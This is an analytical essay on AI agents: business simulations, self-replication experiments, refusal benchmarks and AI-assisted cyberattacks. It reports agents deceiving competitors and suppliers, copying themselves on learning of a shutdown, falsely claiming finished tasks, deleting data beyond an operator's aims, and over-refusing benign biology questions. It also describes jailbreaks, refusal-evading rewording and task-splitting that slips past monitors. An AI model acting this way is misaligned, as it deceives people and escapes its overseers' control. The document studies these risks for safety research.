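None of METR's tasks resembles an aim such as "make money", which has no natural end and no single correct answer. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has agents run vending machines to test them on such an aim. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent manages a business for a year. It chooses stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees, and its record of events grows to many millions of tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added late deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. A model's score is its average over five simulated years.

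In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same simulated San Francisco street, and let them email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), and also lied to suppliers.

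The agents of 2023 lost track of their goal within minutes. The agents in this simulation kept a vending-machine business going through a year of events, and Claude Opus 5 kept deceiving its competitors as part of its strategy. The simulation made this fairly easy, because no real person could sue the agent or refuse to deal with it. A simulated year of running vending machines also involves far less than a year's work, and a balance in dollars can't be converted into a time horizon.

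Agents have had more trouble running real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also mentions an "identity crisis".

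For the second phase of its shop trial, Anthropic used stronger models and gave the agent better tools, including software for keeping track of customers. It also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. Because Anthropic changed several things at once and kept adjusting the set-up, the trial cannot show which change helped most. The Decoder noted that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal mistakes. The agent's customers were employees who wanted bargains, and people would have much stronger reasons to outwit an agent that was trying to steal or stay hidden.

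Humans also did part of the work. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that decide what to sell, what to charge and which suppliers to use, but the company may help with ordering and restock the machines for a fee when an agent asks. The agents therefore depended on a helper who knew they were AI agents and was willing to serve them. This is not a flaw in the trial, since businesses ordinarily pay people for physical work.

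The AI Village gives agents even more freedom. It puts models from several companies in a shared environment where they can send email, build websites, post on social media and coordinate with each other. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews nine months of the project, during which agents pursued goals such as raising money for charity and building an audience for a newsletter. Success at these goals depends on whether strangers donate or subscribe, which agents cannot guarantee by retrying. The Village is better for finding unexpected behaviour than for measuring ability, because the agents affect each other's results and no skilled human has done the same job for comparison.

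### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

The best figures on ordinary long tasks come from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

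Both rates are rising fast, but they are much lower than we would expect from METR's numbers. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 93% of three-hour tasks and 86% of six-hour tasks. The two October figures also do not fit a constant hazard rate. If an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, it should complete 21% of six-hour ones, but the actual figure was 35%. Either the hazard rate falls during a task or, as Zhao's argument suggests, OpenAI's tasks vary greatly in difficulty. The company's breakdown by task type supports the second explanation. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 35% of those that involved launching it and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

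In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses the figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google to argue against using METR's chart in forecasts. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's method to current models would give estimates 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam's OpenAI figure is also shorter than the 20 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far weaker model.

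Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, so they need longer than an employee who already knows the project. Naam puts this effect at up to tenfold, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Employees also choose which tasks to give the agents, and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean an agent can be trusted with 27 hours of somebody's real job. His figures are less useful for judging whether an agent could be dangerous, because they concern 80% reliability, and an attacker may need much less.

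If each of the 100 subtasks in the earlier illustration had only a 35% chance of success per try, a project with five tries per subtask and perfect checking would succeed about 4 times in a million. With twenty tries per subtask, it would succeed 98% of the time, as long as the failures were random and used up only computing time. Repeated tries can make up for a low success rate but not for missed errors, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people spend a long time correcting.

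In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has shown comparable progress at 95% or 99%. He is right about businesses that need dependable work, but a method that works on half its targets, or on one in a hundred, may be good enough for an agent attacking a thousand companies.

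### Checkable tasks and messy goals

METR needs tasks that a program can score, which limits what it can measure. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that its tasks are so artificial that the results show almost nothing about the wider effects of AI. His evidence includes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

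Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because agents that fail at a well-defined eight-hour programming task will probably fail at a vague one too. The horizon is more useful as an upper limit on the length of messy tasks that agents can complete than as an estimate of that length.

Training is a likely reason for the difference. Success is easy to reward when a computer can check the answer, but difficult when a good result takes months to appear. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that other skills might not have sped up in the same way. METR's November tests fit this pattern. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).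 In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may be temporary.

Harmful projects include some work that an agent can check quickly and some that it can't. An agent can see at once whether a stolen password opens an account or a program runs on the target's computer, and try again if it fails. Because of this, and because developers can train models on practice versions of the same tasks, METR's horizons are probably a fair guide to this part. An agent gets no such feedback when it tries to keep an accomplice loyal for a year or guess whether an investigator has become suspicious. A plan for "global dominance" like ChaosGPT's would consist largely of this second kind of work, with opponents who adapt and mistakes that can't be undone. A plan to break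 into one company and copy its files would need much less of it.

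## Can an agent get money, computers and copies of itself?

An agent that can finish a long project still runs on a computer that somebody controls and pays for. If it earned or stole its own computing power and set up working copies elsewhere, it would no longer depend on the person who started it. Researchers call this autonomous replication. The agent would have to:

1. obtain the model, either by copying its weights (the huge file of numbers that training produces) or by paying a company for access
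2. find computers to run on
3. pay for them, or take them without paying
4. install a working copy of itself
5. keep the copy running when bills arrive, software breaks or somebody tries to remove it

Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so an agent would have to steal those. Weights are also large. Those of Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese open-weight model, take up about 119 gigabytes.

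An agent that pays for access to a model has much less data to copy. The forum post *personality self replicators* points out that small text files define an agent built with OpenClaw, a scaffold for long-running agents. These files total about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of those weights. Such an agent could copy itself almost instantly, but the company selling access could cut off every copy it identified.

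### Four agents in 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) counts an agent as capable of replication if it can make money, use it to get computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. The definition leaves out stealing the model's weights because criminals might do that instead. The researchers worried that nobody could put firm limits on what such an agent might do, since thousands of copies could work for years and spend their earnings on more copies.

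"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents, built from versions of GPT-4 and an early Claude, on 12 tasks that it describes as easier than replication. Every agent found a password in a file system. Some also made a phone call, looked up an election result or listed the day's most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-weight model on a rented server. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded.

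The failures resembled AutoGPT's. One agent had to steal a student's university password with a fake email (the student had agreed to this). It took more than a hundred actions, researched a different person with the same name, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a sign-up page. Another had to make sure its own scaffold always restarted after a crash. While testing its solution, it ran a command that would have shut the agent down if the real scaffold had been on that machine.

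These were tests of ability, so when a model refused a task, a human rewrote the refusal and let the run continue. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from replicating. But they thought the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, meaning roughly a hundredfold increase in effective computing power. The finished GPT-4 had already completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had not trained it for anything like replication.

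### RepliBench and the Fudan experiments

In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a much broader set of tests. It has 20 families of tasks, mostly in simulated versions of real services. In one, the agent has to open an account with a cloud provider. In another, it has to get past an identity check with a forged ID card and a matching selfie.

The best of seven models passed 15 of the 20 task families, and 9 in their hardest versions. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a low bar, because a 7% success rate per attempt is enough if attempts are independent. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The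 AI Security Institute expected forgeries to improve as image generators do. It also saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, or refuse after realising they were in a simulation, so some failures may reflect unwillingness.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already claimed more dramatic results with agents built on two open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). One agent made a working copy of itself in 50% of ten trials and the other in 90%, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. The team then tested 32 models and reported success with 11 of them (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that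 make up the weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion parameters.

The researchers told the agent to copy itself, but not how. They gave it access to a target machine and used models whose weights were already available. They counted a trial as successful self-replication if the copy ran separately and answered queries. The agent did not have to find a computer, pay for it or keep the copy running for long.

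Critics objected that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, which is a good reason not to treat copying alone as a "red line". But unlike an ordinary virus, which follows steps its author wrote, these agents worked out the steps themselves, found missing software and stopped programs that got in their way. Pan and colleagues also described cases in which an agent working on another task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to.

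Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the Fudan and RepliBench results and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two conflict. The results are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because agents could install themselves on a computer they had been given but could not yet pass an identity check or reliably stay running. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and agents' ability to install themselves has changed a great deal since then.

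### Copies that break into the next computer

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, removed one of the Fudan agents' advantages. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had agents break into the target before copying anything to it. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and replicate, but the agent had to find the weakness itself. These are the results for the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

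| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Nearly all of the rise from 6% to 81% came from improvement at moving the weights and getting the model running, which is more ordinary computer work than hacking. Opus 4 already broke into this easy target every time, but it could not do those other tasks. Press reports concentrated on the rise and usually presented it as a story about hacking.

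The Claude agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a weaker model, on the machines they broke into. The Qwen agents did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. It did this in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

Such chains were unreliable. In the laboratory version, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one try at each target, it would complete all three in about one of every thousand runs.

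Refusals also reduce how often models copy themselves. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs and left a working copy in 33% of the rest, so its rate over all runs was 15%. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and Air and colleagues could get around their refusals by presenting the task as a security exercise. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Each target had one deliberate weakness, had no system to detect intruders, and stored its login details where real applications rarely do. O'Reilly also thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would almost certainly expose an agent. Air and colleagues accept most of this. They expect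 the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, badly defended and equipped with the graphics processors (GPUs) that the models need.

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile loosened their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy once made this ability a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped that trigger. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

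### Fifteen television boxes

The shortage of suitable servers would matter less if agents could run on household devices. Anthropic tested this in October 2026. According to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, Anthropic's researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 50-step job with 500 tokens of output per step would take about 18 hours just to generate the output.

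In a second experiment, an agent running on GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open-weight model, had to spread a small model through eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other. Anthropic had made the devices easy to enter, and GLM-5.2 was too large to fit on them, so the experiment did not show that a small model could spread by itself. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that models under 30 billion parameters could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic estimated that small models would be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

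Anthropic also had a small model write notes on what had worked, which the next copy then read. The model's success rate at setting up AI software on unfamiliar hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% over several generations of copies. The weights never changed, so the improvement came entirely from the notes.

### Could an agent pay its own way?

In 2024 METR described a threat model called "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Honest work is the most obvious source of money. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent's expected revenue must at least cover the cost of running the model, storing its data and moving the money. The paper cites an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

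That is close to break-even for one small agent. According to Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B needs one processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. Qwen3.5-122B needs two better processors, at $840 to $1,344 a week. At ten cents a post, the blogging agent could barely have paid to run the smaller model at the cheapest rate, with very little left for a second copy. More copies would also have competed for the same readers.

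A platform called iLands has since tried something similar with agents that have to pay for their own computing. It had more than 89,000 of them in early October 2026, according to the company. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad* describes an agent named Wren that offered a Long Island newspaper a 700-word article for $75. At the end of September, Wren noted that it had earned nothing and had resources for five more days. Another agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. By then, 173 agents had gone dormant after running out of money. These cases are little evidence of how the other agents were doing, and an agent that hid what it was might find more customers. But for a population of agents to live on its earnings, most of them must make a profit, and there is no sign of that here. Anthropic's shop agents came closer to making a profit,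 though people restocked the machines for them.

Crime might pay an agent better than legal work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026) tested this indirectly by studying how cybercrime communities used AI. It found almost no discussion of using coding assistants or agents to expand most established crimes, such as ransomware. Criminals did use AI in romance scams and in manipulating search results, where they already knew how to automate their work without detection. That skill remained hard to acquire, especially where companies were fighting back. Most of these criminals were presumably not using the strongest agents, and the study dates from March 2026. Still, if an agent could easily support itself through crime, criminals would probably have noticed.

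An agent could also steal computing power instead of paying for it. Criminals already do this to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The agent would not need a bank account or have to pass an identity check, but it could lose access to the computer whenever the owner noticed.

### When would a population grow?

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapted an equation from biology to work out when such a population would spread. Let N be the number of active agents and τ the time that one attempt to add more takes. If each agent works alone, then on average

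```
τ · dN/dt = N (κq − μ)
```

where q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new agents per success, and μ is the fraction of existing agents lost in the same period to discovery, shutdown or lack of money. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller. Starting with more agents makes no difference, because it raises gains and losses equally.

The success rate an agent would need to keep spreading depends heavily on how quickly defenders remove its copies. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each attempt takes an hour and each success adds one copy. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If half the copies lasted that long, about 0.3% would be lost each hour, and the population would grow as long as one attempt in 350 succeeded. If O'Reilly is right about the noise and defenders found half the copies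 within a day, one attempt in 35 would have to succeed. If they found half within an hour, one in two would have to. Nobody has measured the success rate against ordinary defended companies, counting the time an agent would spend looking for a suitable server.

Palisade's public simulator estimates how fast an agent could copy itself without these obstacles. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the simulator used the laboratory success rates, assumed an unlimited supply of targets, and projected 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which means doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. Growth would slow as the copies used up the easy targets.

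The answer changes if agents work together. Crawley and Tanaka replace q with p, the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, which rises with the amount of useful work C that the group can do:

```
p = 1 − (1 − p₀) · (C/C₀)^(−s)
```

Here p₀ is the chance of success with a reference amount of work C₀, and s measures how much extra searching helps. As an invented example, suppose a lone agent succeeds 2% of the time, s is 0.05, work grows in proportion to the number of agents, and a tenth of the agents disappear each period. If a success adds one new agent for every existing one, the population grows only if p exceeds 10%. Five agents reach 9.6% and die out, while six reach 10.4% and multiply. Biologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect.

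If that is right, a developer could test five agents, correctly find that they cannot sustain themselves, and still be wrong about six. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments. Their conclusion depends on each success adding agents in proportion to the size of the group. This might hold if the agents got into a large data centre where they could all make copies at once. If they instead got into one server with room for one copy, a success would add one agent however many took part. With the same losses, the population could then never sustain more than ten agents.

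Growth also requires copies that can keep solving new problems without help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a METR estimate that autonomous replication would require a time horizon of weeks. If the horizon of public models kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, up from 27 hours. Copying to easy targets already takes an hour or less, so the estimate is mainly useful as a guide to the harder tasks of earning money, hiding and making repairs.

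According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë*, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment that people have already built to run powerful models. An agent inside an AI company would avoid most of this trouble, because the processors and software are already in place and somebody else pays for them. The agent would still have to get permission to use them or get round the controls, and hide its copies among thousands of legitimate ones.

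## What happens when people give capable agents harmful goals?

An agent that works for a criminal does not need money or computers of its own, because the criminal supplies them. It can still fail if the model refuses the work or the target is well defended. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but until 2024 researchers had tested this training almost entirely on chatbots. An agent that fails such a test carries out the harmful task, rather than only explaining how to do it as a chatbot would.

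### How often agents refuse

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures refusal in agents using 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order for a fake passport. The tools are simulated, so no email is actually sent. A program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. The harm score is the average share of these checks that the agent passes. Each task also has a harmless version, in this case reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse.

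These are the results for four of the 15 models, with the plain request and then with a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safety training):

| Model | Refused | Harm score | Refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
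| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |

The jailbreak came from earlier work on chatbots and needed only small changes. It also left the agents about as competent as before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it no longer refused, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the tasks. However, the tasks are easy, and most need only three or four tools. They test whether an agent is willing to start on something harmful, but provide little evidence about whether it could obtain a real forged passport.

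Later results vary just as widely. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, rarely refused even when the request was openly abusive. The scaffold also affects how often agents refuse. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful requests until the researchers added a step in which the model reasons about safety and can choose refusal as an action. Both then refused more than 90% of harmful requests and still completed at least 93% of harmless tasks. GPT-4o had refused about half the requests in AgentHarm, so its initial failure to refuse was probably due more to a scaffold that left little room for refusing than to the model.

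Working through many steps does not by itself seem to make models refuse less often. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models' refusal rates in a single exchange with their rates over a whole run of AgentHarm tasks. The two rates differed by about six percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often over the longer run and four less often. Models that did not refuse generally went on to carry out the harmful task.

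A high refusal rate can also mean that a model cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested chatbots on biology research questions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the questions overall and 92% of the benign ones, while Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1% overall. Both biologists and would-be poisoners who are refused this often will probably switch to another model.

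The biggest limitation of AgentHarm is that its fictional users reveal their harmful intentions. Real attackers can lie about who they are and why they want something, so a model that refuses 85% of these tasks would not necessarily refuse 85% of real attackers.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful plan

Dividing a goal into subtasks makes such lies easier and sometimes unnecessary. In the fundraising appeal for a village hall that does not exist, one copy of the model looks for people who have given to local causes, another writes a letter about a leaking roof, and a third sets up a page for card payments. An honest committee would ask for the same things. The work is fraud only because there is no hall, and each copy sees only its own instructions, which contain nothing its safety training would lead it to refuse.

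The planner in such a team sees more and might refuse, but it does not have to be the same model as the others. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) examined pairing a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that complies but lacks the skill to carry them out. The strong model helped only with related tasks that looked benign. In tests on malicious code and personalised manipulation, every weak model did best with this help, and the pairs outperformed the strong models alone. Testing each model separately would therefore miss what the two can do together.

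Splitting has one disadvantage for the attacker: it produces many requests. If a monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each innocent-looking piece, independently of the others, a project of 200 pieces has an 87% chance of raising at least one flag. A flag helps only if somebody connects it with the other requests, which is hard when the attacker spreads them over several accounts or several companies' models.

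### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

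The attackers' scaffold used Claude to split each attack into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed these to other copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, as real security firms routinely do. The deception worked until the activity had persisted long enough to be detected. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

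Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, write an attack and use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the results. People spent roughly one minute for every 20 to 30 minutes of Claude's work, but they made most of the important decisions.

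Claude also made things up and often overstated what it had found. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a major discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, so people did much of the error-checking that a long project needs. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Sceptical security researchers outside Anthropic complained that it had named no victims and released none of the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would have let others check its account. Anthropic also didn't explain how it had arrived at 80 to 90%. If it counted commands, the agent would get a large share of almost any attack, even one that depended heavily on humans. The attackers used mostly standard, freely available hacking tools, and Anthropic sells the model whose abilities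 its account emphasises. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentage, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened. A 2026 case with much better evidence showed the same pattern.

### Attackers in 2026

An attacker carelessly copied several AI agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered them, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory, and passed it to the research group OALABS. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes what the group found in more than 1,000 sessions, which included the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning.

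One man broke into at least 14 companies, almost entirely through Claude. His instructions were often as vague as "recon this". Claude then researched the target, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. The man does not seem to have known much about hacking. He also seems to have known little about hiding his identity, since he asked Claude to improve his CV, which had his full name on it.

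Across those sessions, Claude blocked him nine times for breaking its rules, and OpenAI's Codex blocked him once. He usually claimed to be doing authorised security work. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which no honest tester would need to know. He generally got past them by rewording the request. The logs contain no sign that he made money. The OALABS researchers doubted that anyone could reliably tell his requests from those of honest professionals, and argued that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers.

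Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the company's most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and this time Anthropic published many of the technical traces. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. For a month, the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys (the passwords that let software use a paid model). This partly answers how an agent could get computing power, because the activist did not have to rent any; the keys' owners were paying for it.

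Other groups automated hacking work that used to need experts. A Russian espionage group had agents test whether security software could detect its malware and rewrite the malware until it could not. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in network equipment, and found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. An affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion gang used agents for nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

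Some attackers in these cases chose every target and supervised each step, while others left teams of agents running against several victims for hours or days. According to Anthropic, people generally still picked the targets, reviewed what the agents returned and decided how to profit from it. The most autonomous attacks were not necessarily the most harmful, since a human directed every step in several of the worst break-ins.

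Two attacks may have gone further. Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* recounts one of them, an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig described and named JADEPUFFER. The agent broke in through a server with a known, unrepaired flaw, found passwords there, and used them to reach a company database. When its first attempt to log in to a new account failed, it worked out why, rewrote its code and logged in, all within 31 seconds. It then encrypted more than 1,300 records, left a ransom note and began deleting whole databases.

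The login was fixed in 31 seconds, which is good evidence that no person fixed it. The speed doesn't show who chose the victim or what instructions the agent had. Sysdig reconstructed the attack from code left on the victim's machines and did not have the prompts. The deletions are especially hard to interpret. Destroying data takes away much of a victim's reason to pay, so the agent may have been following a bad plan or gone beyond what its operator wanted.

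In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the attackers' system watches for fixes to widely used software, works out the flaw behind each fix, writes an attack and launches it against sites that have not installed the update. Stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google had not previously seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

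Sysdig and Google can both claim a first because they define it slightly differently, and neither can see every attack. Even in Google's case, people built the system. Its settings file included a comment in Russian showing the user where to enter API keys. The system also combined models from leading companies with models on the attackers' own machines, much like the pairs of models in the 2024 research, although Google did not report that the attackers did this to avoid refusals. The system left conspicuous traces, which suggests that attackers who want to stay hidden for months still have a reason to keep a person involved.

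Such cases are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts posing a medium or higher risk on Anthropic's own scale rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify.

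### What changed after ChaosGPT

In 2023, ChaosGPT already ran without anyone approving its actions. The spies who used Claude in 2025 supervised it much more closely, and attackers in 2026 gave their agents no more freedom than ChaosGPT had. The difference is that an unattended agent can now achieve something.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to estimate time horizons for models going back to 2019. The horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026, and it has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Extending the trend backwards gives a horizon of roughly 5 to 15 minutes for the best models of spring 2023. The three-hour figure may be an underestimate. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of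 two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, and an attacker with stolen keys has little reason to limit token use.

The goals also changed. The attackers in the 2026 cases wanted money, secrets or political damage, and none seems to have asked an agent to destroy humanity. Their goals mostly called for work that an agent can check quickly. Most of the attacks were familiar ones that exploited stolen passwords and outdated software, and Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. Agents let attackers use old methods against many more targets, including ones that would not have been worth a skilled person's time.

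Between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, human direction shrank from approving each major step to, at the extreme, setting up a system and leaving it to work out how to break in. But in every case here, a person wanted the harm or something that required it. The cases are therefore good evidence that agents' reluctance does little to stop them when someone else supplies a harmful aim and a plausible excuse, but they don't help much in judging whether agents would choose such aims themselves.

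### Models that anyone can download

Because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, the company could end the 2025 campaign by banning accounts. Nobody can ban an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and no company sees the requests that would let it connect the innocent-looking pieces of a plan. Anyone with the weights can remove the safety training, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) pointed out. A developer that later finds a weakness cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

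Some of these models rarely refuse harmful tasks even before anyone tries to remove their refusals. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, offensive hacking and risky biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

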